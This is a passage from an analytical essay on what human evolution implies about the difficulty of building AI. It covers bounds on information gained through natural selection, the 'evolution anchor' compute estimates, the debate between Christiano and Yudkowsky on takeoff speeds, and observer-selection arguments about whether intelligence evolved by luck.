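The time available also limits how much information selection could have stored. Yoo and colleagues date the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, while *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* puts it at about 7 million. At 25 years per generation, 6.5 million years is 260,000 generations. Suppose half of the young in each generation fail to reproduce because of their genes. Selecting one of two halves is a yes-or-no choice, so the simplest estimate allows one bit per generation. The total is 260,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes, the size of 5,000 words of plain text.

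J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of population genetics, proposed the first limit of this kind in 1957. A new variant can replace an old one only if carriers of the old one die or fail to breed, and a species' reproductive capacity limits how fast that can happen, as a review essay in Inference explains. Haldane estimated that a typical replacement requires about 30 times as many deaths, spread over many generations, as there are individuals in the population. A species that can lose a tenth of each generation this way could complete one replacement every 300 generations, so our ancestors would have had time for only about 870 replacements.

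Motoo Kimura converted the cost into bits in 1961. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* counts him among the first to treat natural selection as a way of gaining information about the environment. He measured the information gained when one gene variant replaces another by how unlikely the replacement would have been without selection. A new mutation present in one copy among 20,000 has a 1-in-20,000 chance of taking over by luck, so if selection makes it take over, the population gains log2(20,000), or about 14 bits. Kimura estimated the rate of gain at 0.29 bits per generation.

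Robert Worden applied similar reasoning to the brain in 1995. He calculated that selection could add a few bits of information per generation to a whole organism, but only a fraction of a bit to any one part. He concluded that the human brain differs from the chimpanzee's by at most 5 kilobytes of genetic design information. He thought this too little to specify an inborn faculty for language, unless the faculty relied heavily on abilities that other primates already had.

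These limits are too strict, because one death can remove many bad variants at once. In 2003 the physicist David MacKay showed how much sexual reproduction helps. Suppose that 10,000 sites in the genome each have a good and a bad variant, equally common. A child inherits 5,000 good variants, give or take 50. If only the better half of the children breed, the average rises by about 40 in the first generation. Recombination (the shuffling of the parents' genes) then restores most of the spread, so selection can raise the average by nearly as much in the next generation. The gain grows with the square root of the number of sites, and with 100 million sites it would be thousands of bits per generation. Without recombination, good variants in different families can't come together in one descendant, and the gain stays at around one bit.

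MacKay's result depends on each site contributing its own small benefit, but Hledík and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't need this assumption. They measure the strength of selection in one generation by C, the sum over all genotypes of x × w × log2(w), where x is the share of the population with a given genotype and w is its fitness relative to the average. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C is 1 bit. Under the early limits, selection could store at most C. The new bound is kNC, where N is the population size and k is 2 if selection acts on the choice of both parents.

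The factor N comes from weak selection. If selection is so strong that only carriers of a new variant can breed, the variant takes over at once, and most of the selection goes into speeding up the takeover, which leaves no trace in the final genome. Weak selection slightly changes the odds of something that chance would have settled anyway. This uses very few bits of selection, and the effects of many such sites add up. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, each giving a 1 per cent advantage. Once the population had settled, each site held less than a tenth of a bit of information, and all the sites together held 88 bits, with 0.0012 bits of selection per generation.

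In an example for humans, Hledík and colleagues assumed an effective population of 10,000 and a modest amount of selection, which gives a ceiling of 600 bits per generation.

| Limit | Bits per generation | Total over 260,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | 9 kilobytes |
| Half of the young fail to breed | 1 | 32 kilobytes |
| Worden, whole organism | a few | about 100 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, human example | 600 | 20 megabytes |

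Twenty megabytes is nearly the size of the whole list of single-letter changes on the human branch, so this ceiling rules out very little. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that human evolution came close to it, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. The figure of 32 kilobytes is a reasonable round number for the strongly selected changes, though it is neither a measurement nor a firm maximum. At 14 bits each, it would cover about 18,000 changes, close to the upper count from proteins and accelerated regions. But the agreement may be luck, as both figures depend on generous guesses.

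### How does a useful variant spread?

To describe the search step by step, we need more than a limit on the total. We need the chance that a useful mutation reaches fixation, meaning that every member of the population carries it, and the time this takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the standard formulas. If carriers leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as others, a single new mutation has a chance of about 2s of reaching fixation, and if it does, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of fixation. In a population of 500,000, those that reach it take about 875 generations, or 22,000 years. The other 94 per cent disappear by chance, usually while only a few individuals carry them.

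The mutation also has to occur. A given letter of the genome changes about once in every 100 million times it is copied, and a third of those changes produce the letter that helps. With an effective population of 10,000, a common estimate for humans, there are 20,000 copies of the genome, so the right mutation turns up about once in 15,000 generations. Since only one in 17 survives, the expected wait for one that does is 250,000 generations, almost the whole time since the split. If the advantage is 1 per cent, the wait is 750,000 generations. So our ancestors must have missed many improvements that were a single letter away, and selection could make steady progress only because there were many ways to improve.

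Variants can spread at the same time if they help independently, but they must spread one after another if each depends on the last. Yudkowsky explains that if B helps only those who already have A, selection will hardly favour B until A is common, and if C needs both, it must wait for both. At 875 generations per step, 260,000 generations allow about 300 dependent steps in a row. The true limit is somewhat looser because steps can overlap a little and stronger advantages spread faster, but the wait for each mutation tightens it again. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why human brains look so much like chimpanzee brains even if selection on intelligence was intense. More selection can spread more variants in parallel, but it can't quickly build new machinery that requires a long series of dependent steps.

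The wait is much longer if A does nothing useful by itself. Durrett and Schmidt (2008), in *Waiting for two mutations*, calculated the wait for a change in gene control. The first mutation disables a binding site, and the second creates a new one nearby. A binding site is a short stretch of DNA where a protein attaches to switch a gene on or off. If the first mutation is neutral and the two occur at rates u1 and u2 per generation, the average wait until an individual carries both is about 1/(2N × u1 × √u2) generations, where N is the effective population size. For humans, with u1 at 1 in 10 million and u2 at 1 in 300 million, the formula gives 216 million years, and their simulation gave 162 million. Fruit flies, with an effective population of 2.5 million, need at most a few million years.

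The square root makes the human wait about 17,000 times shorter. Most families that carry the first mutation die out soon, but a few grow by chance to thousands of members, and every member is another opportunity for the second mutation. Michael Behe, a biochemist who argues for intelligent design, had estimated from drug resistance in malaria parasites that humans would wait a million billion years for a comparable pair. Durrett and Schmidt pointed out that this was about five million times their own figure. Behe (2009), in *Waiting Longer for Two Mutations*, called their work "seriously flawed". In *Reply to Michael Behe* (2009), Durrett and Schmidt identified the square root as the main difference, because his calculation wrongly assumed that the two mutations must occur almost simultaneously.

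Even so, 162 million years is 25 times longer than our branch has existed. The chance that one particular pair turned up in even one person since the split is about 4 per cent. But evolution doesn't need one particular pair. If 1,000 different pairs would have been useful, about 40 of them should have turned up, though chance would have eliminated most of those. Durrett and Schmidt note that a gene's control region can be up to a million bases long, which offers many places for a new site, and that a population divided into small groups would probably find pairs faster. The common ancestor's larger population would also have helped. With an effective size of 198,000, the formula gives a wait of about 11 million years.

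Graded feedback makes an even greater difference. In an earlier paper, *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear* (2007), Durrett and Schmidt calculated how long it takes for an eight-letter binding site to appear somewhere in a stretch of 1,000 bases. If all eight letters have to be right and the stretch contains no near match, the average wait is 650 million years. If the protein will also bind to a site with seven correct letters, as many real proteins do, the average wait for a site of the same length falls to about 60,000 years.

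The gene *ARHGAP11B* may be an example of a pair of changes. It arose on the human branch around 5 million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. Marta Florio and colleagues found in 2016 that a later change of one letter, from C to G, altered the protein so that it increases the number of dividing cells that produce the cortex. The original copy lacked this effect, so the extra cells cannot explain why it stayed in the population until the second change.

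Selection also doesn't have to wait for new mutations when the population already varies. Breeders make a plant or animal larger by shifting the frequencies of hundreds of existing variants at once. The human brain is more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Spread evenly over 260,000 generations, that growth is about 0.0005 per cent per generation. People's brain sizes today typically differ from the average by about 10 per cent, so selection needed to shift the average by only about one twenty-thousandth of that amount each generation. Brain growth came in spurts, but even a rate a hundred times faster would have required little selection.

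Herbert Wilf and Warren Ewens modelled parallel progress in *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010). A player tries to guess a long word, keeps every correct letter and guesses again only at the wrong ones. With an alphabet of 40 letters, a word of 20,000 letters takes about 400 rounds on average. If the player had to guess the whole word afresh each time, the number of rounds would have 32,000 digits. Wilf and Ewens concluded that there has been ample time for evolution. But their model assumes that every correct letter shows its benefit at once, so it can't be used to test whether real genomes gave selection that kind of feedback.

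### What could 26 billion trials have found?

We can apply Baum's comparison of trials with bits to the step from ape to human. Suppose the ancestral population averaged 100,000 individuals. Over 260,000 generations, that makes 2.6 × 10^10 lives, each testing one genome. With all-or-nothing feedback, this many tries are about enough to find a target of 35 bits. Specifying a change to a single letter of the genome takes 33 bits, because there are 3 billion positions and three possible new letters for each. So a blind search for a complete design could have found only about one such change.

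Counting mutations leads to the same conclusion. Each newborn carries about 60 new mutations, so every possible single-letter change occurred about 170 times during the whole period. The chance that two particular changes ever arose in the same newborn is about one in a million. Random drift raises the odds of getting both, as Durrett and Schmidt showed, but only to a few per cent for any particular pair.

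All the estimates of the selected difference are at least hundreds of times larger than 35 bits. If they are even roughly right, our ancestors did not live through nearly enough generations for natural selection to find the change by blind guessing, so selection had graded feedback nearly all the way from ape to human. This counts against the objection that a short design may be as hard to find as a passcode, at least for this particular addition. If the estimates are wrong and the change that mattered came to 35 bits or less, blind search could have found it in some 26 billion tries.

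Still, the argument gives only limited support to hopes of quick progress in AI. Even if graded improvements led nearly all the way from ape to human, there could have been gaps. Tens of thousands of bits of graded progress could include one pair of mutations that was useless until both were in place. If the crucial improvement in thinking lay beyond that pair, a hill climber without the same luck would have stopped short of it. Selection also rewarded reproduction, not intelligence as such. Better control of the voice or a better memory for allies may have helped our ancestors reproduce at every stage for reasons that don't show up in a test of intelligence, so engineers who score their systems on such tests may see no gain from similar steps. And each of the 26 billion trials was a life, with years of growing and learning before it produced a result.

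The starting point also matters, because the search began with an ape's genome, in which a random change usually leaves a working animal and sometimes a slightly better one. Random changes to most computer programs break them. Finally, we can only examine a lineage that succeeded, which raises the problem of observer selection.

### Did only a few settings have to change?

The estimates so far are based on changes in DNA, but the change in design may take much less information to describe. Thousands of variants can affect the same trait, such as how long the cells that produce the cortex keep dividing. If the difference between the two brains lies mostly in growth and timing, selection only had to adjust a few settings. Specifying twenty settings with 16 possible values each takes 80 bits, or 10 bytes. A searcher who could measure the effect of each setting separately would need at most about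 300 tries to get them all right.

There is some evidence for this besides the anatomical likeness Yudkowsky points to. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found in 2009 that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected in a primate brain of that size. The duplicated genes fit this pattern too. In laboratory experiments, *NOTCH2NL* keeps the stem cells of the cortex dividing for longer, and *SRGAP2C* makes connections between neurons mature more slowly, which leaves more time for experience to shape them.

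But gross anatomy and neuron counts would look much the same if evolution had also changed neurons' learning rules or a few of the connections between regions. Size alone is not enough for human intelligence, since elephants and some whales have bigger brains than we do. The 80 bits are also a conditional description length, since they only describe how to adjust a working ape brain.

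## What does the length of evolution's search say about the difficulty of the problem?

The 26 billion lives between ape and human were the short final part of a search that began with the first nervous systems, more than half a billion years ago. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments based on the whole search. The first is that since natural selection produced intelligence, a fast enough computer could do the same by simulating it. The second treats evolution as evidence that the problem can't be extremely hard, because a process with no foresight solved it, and concludes that people will probably solve it by some method of their own. The first argument requires an estimate of how much computing the simulation would take, and the second requires some reason to think that evolution didn't just get lucky.

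### How much computing did evolution do?

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals, because a simulation would have to run each animal's brain to find out how well it did. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each had 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, that would make 10^24 neurons, which they multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, giving 10^25. The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. For each second of the neuron's life, a very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP (arithmetic operations on a computer), and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. More detailed models need up to 10,000 times as much as the realistic one, while models that lump many neurons together may need only 1 FLOP per neuron.

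They conclude that a computer would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second to replay a billion years of this in a single year. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one looks like a slip. Simulating 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP per second each, a billion times faster than life, would take 10^34 FLOP per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. If that improved tenfold every 6.7 years, as they assumed, it would reach about 10^31 after another century.

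Shulman and Bostrom also give reasons why an engineer could manage with far less search than evolution. Much of natural selection's work went into things that a computer doesn't need, such as the chemistry that powers cells. Generations of competition with parasites improved animals' immune systems but not their brains. Selection often worked against intelligence, since a better brain can use more energy and take longer to mature, and extra learning ability is wasted on an animal that will probably die young. The same lethal mutations also kept recurring. An engineer could avoid much of this by scoring simulated creatures on a series of gradually harder intelligence tests, but they could not say how much that would save. For all they knew, it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the copying argument might need a saving of 30.

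Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a simpler estimate, known as the evolution anchor, in a 2020 report that forecast AI from several biological quantities. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere 2022) quotes her reasoning. About 10^21 nematodes (tiny worms) are alive at any time, and if each performs the equivalent of 10,000 FLOP per second, together they perform 10^25. Today's 7 billion people, at 10^15 each, almost match that, but for most of history there were far fewer people and probably just as many worms. Cotra therefore treated the typical animal as a nematode. She multiplied 10^25 by 10^16 seconds, about 300 million years, and got 10^41 FLOP. This is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10^41 FLOP over the year.

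Cotra offered 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound and thought the real requirement was probably many orders of magnitude lower. Sempere worries that this figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects the corrections that critics had proposed. The largest, for a molecule-by-molecule simulation of the whole Earth, raises the total to 10^60 FLOP. That simulation would be unnecessary if Shulman and Bostrom are right that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature.

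Ahuja and Schmidt also checked the anchor with a different method. Ege Erdil, another critic, had estimated how much computation the sunlight that has reached the Earth could power if it used the least energy physics allows, and got an upper limit of 10^45. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of a human brain, which gave 6 × 10^40, and then with that of a whole human body, which gave 2 × 10^40. Both results are close to the anchor's 10^41, which is some reassurance that the anchor is not wildly wrong as a count of the computation animals' brains did.

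Jennifer Lin, in *Biological anchors external review*, questions whether 10^41 FLOP is an upper bound. Anyone who runs an evolutionary search on a computer must first specify a range of possible designs that includes one that works and is small enough to search. Nobody knows how to do this for minds. If the range is too narrow, no amount of computing will find a working design, and if it is too wide, the search might need far more than 10^41 FLOP. In *A review of the bio anchors report*, a reader puts only 5 per cent on the brain depending on some special ingredient that such a search would miss, and calls that generous. Lin agrees that her own figure is more like 50 per cent. She adds that the calculation may not sway people who think the special ingredient is large.

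Her objection seems to me stronger than a disagreement over percentages suggests, because natural selection had solved this problem before the count begins. By the time the first neurons appeared, evolution had been shaping single cells and their genomes for some 3 billion years, and many random changes to the resulting DNA still produced a working animal. Shulman and Bostrom mention that Baum counted this organisation of the genome among evolution's achievements relevant to AI. An engineer would have to find a substitute for it, but the evolution anchor leaves out the search that produced it.

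### What would the last stretch cost by itself?

At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years. Twenty-six billion such lives come to 2.6 × 10^34 FLOP. This estimate is somewhat too high, since our ancestors had smaller brains than ours and many died young, but another factor of three would hardly matter.

For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. This was the largest known training run at the time, and the same amount of computation could run 500 human brains for 30 years. Re-running the evolution of hominins, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees, would take about 50 million times as much computation as training Grok 4. The largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so one in late 2026 could be several times bigger than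 Grok 4's. If that growth continued, the largest run would reach 10^34 FLOP in the second half of the 2030s, though money or electricity may well run out first.

So we can't yet repeat even the last stretch of evolution by brute force. But 10^34 FLOP is a strange measure of difficulty. If selection stored about 260,000 bits over that time, one for each generation, then each bit took about 10^29 FLOP, or 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Nearly all the computing went into what individual brains learned during their lives, and it affected natural selection only through how many children each individual left.

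Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that evolution put billions of times more optimisation into learning within lifetimes than into selection between them, but that what each individual learned was lost at death. He thinks human abilities grew rapidly once people could pass on enough of what they had learned to overcome this loss. Developers already keep what their systems learn, so Pope doesn't expect AI to repeat that jump. If he is right, a large part of the 10^34 reflects wasted optimisation.

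The figure also assumes that the search starts with an ape, as natural selection's did. By Cotra's count, all the evolution before that last stretch took about 4 million times as much computation. Engineers start instead with computers, mathematics and the AI systems they have built so far. If those systems contain the equivalent of an ape's learning algorithm, the figure for the last stretch is the relevant one. Otherwise, some of the earlier search counts too, and nobody can say how much.

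The full 10^41 FLOP may still be the wrong estimate for the rest. Most of it comes from worms on branches of the tree of life that don't lead to us, and selection among those worms didn't help build a primate brain. If our own line of descent averaged a billion animals at a time with brains the size of a mouse's, which is a high estimate for most of its history, and each brain performed 10^12 FLOP per second, the total over 600 million years would be about 2 × 10^37 FLOP. That is a five-thousandth of Cotra's total. The other branches should be counted only if any of them might have led to something like us and ours happened to be the one that did.

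Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, an ancestor that appeared about 1.8 million years ago, and then needed another 90 years to reach the human level. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get as far as *erectus*, he reasons, and someone who can build an *erectus* has already built nearly every part of a human brain. If it happened anyway, he would conclude that the engineers had found a way to match *erectus* on most problems without building anything like one, much as chess programs beat people by quite different means. This exception is a large one, because the relative lengths of evolution's stretches apply only to a project that follows roughly the same route, and nobody built today's AI systems by first building a worm, a mouse and an ape.

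### What did selection favour before there were humans?

These figures treat all of that computing as if it had gone into one problem. Paul Christiano, who expects AI to improve steadily rather than in a sudden leap, argued in 2018 that this misreads the evolutionary record. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce his argument at length, with Yudkowsky's objections. Christiano wrote that chimpanzees "are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". In his account, evolution selects only for fitness, which changes steadily, while other traits can change quickly or not at all. Chimpanzees were therefore not a failed attempt at a technological animal. People will select AI systems for usefulness at every stage, so he expects usefulness to rise steadily.

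He gave two reasons why selection neglected traits that later proved so valuable. Selection can't favour a trait because of skills that will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also works mostly on individuals, who hardly benefit from passing on knowledge to the next generation, however much the group gains. One reader, in the discussion of *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, restates the view as saying that evolution moved at random with respect to general intelligence until quite recently, and that once selection began to favour intelligence strongly, progress was steady and, by evolutionary standards, fast. On that reading, the relevant search excludes hundreds of millions of years and includes only a few million years of fairly direct search.

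Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, tests this by asking why chimpanzees have so little culture. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, grants them good general cognition and good social skills. What they lack are language, accurate imitation and teaching. He considers three explanations and gives each a rough probability:

- Culture may bring little benefit until an animal's other abilities are nearly human (40 per cent).
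- Some culture would have helped chimpanzees all along, but selection on individuals failed to favour it (45 per cent).
- The skills behind culture may be so complex that they take a long time to evolve (15 per cent).

Only the 45 per cent explanation fits Christiano's argument well. It is somewhat plausible, because a talker gains nothing without a listener, and a listener may be lied to. But many animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar obstacles, often starting among relatives.

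Ngo supports the view that culture becomes useful only late by citing modelling work on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill survives about 10 rounds of copying on average. At 95 per cent it survives about 20, and at 99 per cent about 100. A small improvement in copying can therefore greatly increase how much a group accumulates. A commenter objects that some skills are easier to teach than others, as catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. Even if each skill has a sharp threshold, the number of skills a group can keep might therefore still grow gradually as copying improves.

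Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, replied that the important question is whether people would overlook the kind of simple changes that set humans apart. He compared evolution to a physics student who learns abstract algebra unusually fast because physics has already taught her most of what it requires. Someone who tracked only her algebra would see a sudden leap, but it would be odd to say she had overlooked algebra until then, because she was studying physics. In Shah's view, people could be as clumsy as natural selection and still make steady progress, as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness.

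Ngo thinks researchers may fail to keep looking in the right place. They can spend years on an unproductive approach while computers get faster, then make a great leap when somebody notices a simple change. He gave only a 30 per cent probability to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement. He also proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to improve much more smoothly than our ancestors did, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence. Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Nobody has run the experiment, and we can't work out its result from the fossil record.

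Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that Christiano had shown only that AI might go differently, and had then treated smooth progress as the default. He argued that natural selection works by adding genes, and that it did not add very many between ape and human. Yet brains that had evolved for chipping hand-axes, carrying water and outwitting other people could also build nuclear power stations. He concluded that some possible designs must gain a great many abilities at once from a small addition, whatever selection was favouring at the time. He conceded that the path should look somewhat different when people select for generality directly, and that AI systems such as GPT-3 had already become general in a shallow way that no animal had, by absorbing far more data than any animal could.

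*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* supports him with a point about hill climbing. Evolution takes only small steps, so if ability shot up, the slope there must have been steep. A method that always moves in the direction of fastest improvement should meet steep slopes in ability more often when it climbs toward ability directly than when it climbs toward something else. According to the essay, though, researchers probably don't climb toward ability directly, since they score their systems on narrow tests that are only proxies for intelligence.

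Most of this disagreement is about whether progress will be smooth, not how long the search is. The two sides are closer on length than they sound. Both think natural selection arrived at general intelligence while favouring other things, and another reader of *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* remarks that people may also stumble on what evolution found by accident, especially if they are looking for it. That makes 10^41 FLOP a poor guide to the difficulty, and probably much too high. But the doubt about tests is a reason to lower that figure by less. If accurate copying among many individuals set our ancestors apart, a laboratory that scores one system at a time on puzzles could miss it, as natural selection may have done for millions of years.

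### Did each gain cost more than the last?

Yudkowsky looked in the hominin record for signs that improvements in thinking had become harder for evolution to find, and he found none. If each improvement had required ten times as much selection as the one before, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ancestor that walked upright, from *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million separate *erectus* from us. He judged that brain size, traces of tools and fire, and throats shaped for speech had all advanced at a steady or slightly increasing rate.

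Round numbers for brain volume support his view: 450 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus*, 900 for early *erectus* and 1,350 today. Volume grew by 140 cubic centimetres per million years over the first interval and 250 over the second. In proportional terms, the rate stayed at about 25 per cent per million years. Volume is only a rough measure of ability, but if better brains had been getting drastically harder to find, these figures ought to show some slowdown.

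He also argues from the absence of rivals. If later gains had been much harder to evolve than earlier ones, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have caught up. Many species are poisonous, for example, and none is far ahead of all the others. By the same logic, chimpanzees should have developed a simple protolanguage while our ancestors were still evolving full grammar.

This is less convincing, because our ancestors had near rivals until recently. Neanderthals and other large-brained humans lived alongside our species for most of its existence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have caused mass extinctions and occupied the niche for clever tool-users, so the first species to fill it may have prevented others from doing the same.

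Yudkowsky himself raised the main weakness in his interpretation of the pace of brain growth, which is that selection for intelligence grew stronger over time. As our ancestors did more with their brains, their success depended more on brains and less on teeth or speed. If brains grew at a constant proportional rate while selection on them became five times as intense, each unit of selection produced a fifth as much proportional growth at the end as at the beginning. He allows that the intensity might have increased a thousandfold.

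He answers that a mutation with a very small advantage rarely spreads through the whole population. If new mutations had become almost worthless, evolution would have stalled no matter how much of the competition was about brains. He concludes that the benefit per mutation can't have fallen far.

But this sets a minimum on how much each mutation increased fitness, whereas an engineer cares about how much it improved thinking. Suppose that a mutation makes its carrier 1 per cent better at learning from others. The advantage is slight in a band with a few simple tools, where there is little to learn, but much larger in a band with fire, traps, poisons, medicines and gossip. So as culture grew, natural selection could have kept up its pace even if the improvements in the brain got smaller and smaller. Yudkowsky recognises one version of this, in which people compete for mates who seem even slightly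 cleverer, but he calls the interpretations needed to get diminishing returns "baroque". The cultural version doesn't seem baroque to me, because it follows from the ordinary idea that learning is worth more where there is more to learn.

So the evolutionary record shows no sign that progress became extremely difficult between ape and human, and it makes it hard to believe that each step took ten times as much selection as the one before. It can't rule out that the last improvements took several times as much selection as the first.

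### Could it all have been luck?

The argument so far has treated evolution's success as evidence about how hard intelligence is to find, but this evidence is subject to an observer selection effect. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, whether one planet in ten produces intelligent life or one in 10^1000.

Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar. We can reasonably infer from bats that sonar is not absurdly hard to evolve, because we would be here to notice if it hadn't evolved. If sonar evolves either on every planet like ours or on one in a hundred, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the first possibility over the second by 100. We can't draw a similar inference about intelligence from our own existence, because we wouldn't be here to notice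 if intelligence hadn't evolved.

This result assumes that we should reason as though we were random members of the class of all observers, which philosophers call the Self-Sampling Assumption. A rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, adds that our existence favours theories on which many observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. The self-sampling rule gives even odds before you see your room number, because everyone finds themselves in a room either way. If your number is between 1 and 10, the probability of heads rises to 100/101, because everyone would have such a number on heads and only 1 per cent would on tails. The self-indication rule starts at 100 to 1 in favour of tails, since a hundred times as many people would exist, and seeing a low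 number brings the odds back to even.

Applied to planets, the self-indication rule is nearly enough to settle whether intelligence evolves easily. If it does, there should be vastly more observers like us, so the rule multiplies the odds of easy evolution by something like 10^1000. Evidence that made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as likely would barely change the conclusion. Our late arrival in the Earth's life and the lack of visible aliens count against the greatest possible ease, but the rule still makes it very unlikely that intelligence evolved by freakish luck. Many people distrust the rule because it answers a biological question with almost no biological evidence. It also implies that we should be certain the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as we gave that any chance to begin with.

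Under the self-sampling rule we have to look at the evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom find a good deal that the selection effect can't explain away. Observers must have intelligence in their own ancestry, but intelligence needn't have evolved independently in other lineages, as it has. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago, and one called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split off about 100 million years ago, compare well with the great apes in several respects. So the evolution of something like an ape's brain from a worm's was probably not a fluke.

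However, the common ancestor may have had some rare feature that made all these brains possible. Eyes are a precedent. Humans, octopuses and flies evolved very different eyes, but they all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same controlling genes, inherited from a common ancestor. A crow's brain may also work in a way that could never be extended to human thinking. And the cases may not be fully independent. Some older fossil data suggest that land animals' brains stopped growing relative to their bodies during the age of the dinosaurs and began again only after the extinction that ended it. If so, the asteroid that caused the extinction contributed to the evolution of both crows' and elephants' brains.

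### What timing adds

The timing of evolution provides another clue, which the economist Robin Hanson explains with an analogy about locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only about the rare people who open all five in time. In a successful run, the two easiest locks open about as quickly as usual. The other three each take about a quarter of an hour, so the times don't show which was the 100-hour lock. About a quarter of an hour is also left at the end.

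A hard step in evolution is one that would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. If n such steps were all completed while the planet was habitable, the chance that they finished within a fraction f of the habitable period is f^n. Intelligence appeared on Earth after about four fifths of that period, with roughly a billion years left. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing so early is 0.8^7, or 21 per cent. With 20, it is about 1 per cent. Our line might therefore have got through a handful of hard steps by luck, but it can't have relied on luck all the way from microbe to human.

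The timing of our arrival also counts against intelligence being very easy to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that if intelligence typically took 50 million years to evolve, we should expect to find ourselves early in our planet's life. We arrived late, so the typical time is either close to the lifetime of a planet, which would be a coincidence, or far longer. Carter thought the second much more likely, in which case most planets like ours never produce intelligent life.

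The timing of the hard steps matters most for the question of AI. Suppose there were five, the last of which produced us. The model spreads the other four over about 4.4 billion years, so the chance that even one of them falls within the 6.5 million years since our line split from the chimpanzees' is below 1 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since the split. But the model can't rule out that the last step occurred in that period, because observers appear immediately after the last hard step, whatever it was, so it will always look recent to them.

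Yudkowsky goes further and says that the time from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is too short to be a plausible hard step. But the wait for such a step began when animals first had everything they needed to take it. If animals as clever as apes have existed for 25 million years, and there were five hard steps, the chance that the last wait was so short is about 2 per cent. This is strong evidence against a hard step between ape and human, unless some further requirement, such as free hands or the right climate, had only just been met. Shulman's slides include such a step as one of three possible explanations for clever crows and octopuses. The other two are that human intelligence is easy to evolve and that the common ancestor had an unusually extensible brain.

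### The step with the least evidence behind it

Convergent evolution provides evidence only up to the level of crows, octopuses and elephants. No lineage but ours has produced a species that builds telescopes, so the step from ape to human, on which the argument depends, has only one example. That example is not strong evidence that the step is easy, because any observers would find that their own lineage had taken it. The absence of other examples is not strong evidence of difficulty either, if the first technological species prevents others from evolving.

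The size of the hominin search does limit how much luck could have contributed. Its 26 billion lives were enough to find about 35 bits by blind search. If the same trial took place on 10^22 planets, a generous number for the observable universe, and we live on the one where it succeeded, luck could have supplied another 73 bits, for a total of 108. All the estimates of the selected difference are in the tens of thousands of bits or more, so even with that much luck, natural selection must have had graded feedback for most of the way. Luck could still have carried our ancestors across one serious gap in that feedback, since 73 bits are enough to specify two particular single-letter mutations that had to occur together with whatever else was needed. And if the difference that mattered was only twenty settings for brain growth, which take 80 bits, blind luck on one planet among 10^22 could have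 found them all. Luck could have done more if the universe is far larger than the part we can see.

According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil's correction for such effects raises the evolution anchor by at most six orders of magnitude, to 10^47 FLOP. Six orders of magnitude is about 20 bits, so his allowance for luck is modest compared with what 10^22 planets would permit.

Shulman and Bostrom describe another kind of luck, which we could not detect with any timing argument. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first design takes over every niche and is rarely one that could evolve into a human mind. Evolution would then reach a dead end on most planets, and observers would exist only on the lucky few, where intelligence had evolved quickly. The step from ape to human would look easy to them, and it would have been easy starting from an ape, because the improbable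 part was the origin, in much earlier animals, of the kind of brain that apes inherited. Engineers could run into a similar dead end, though they are better able than natural selection to start again with another design.

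## What do researchers have that natural selection lacks, and what do they lack?

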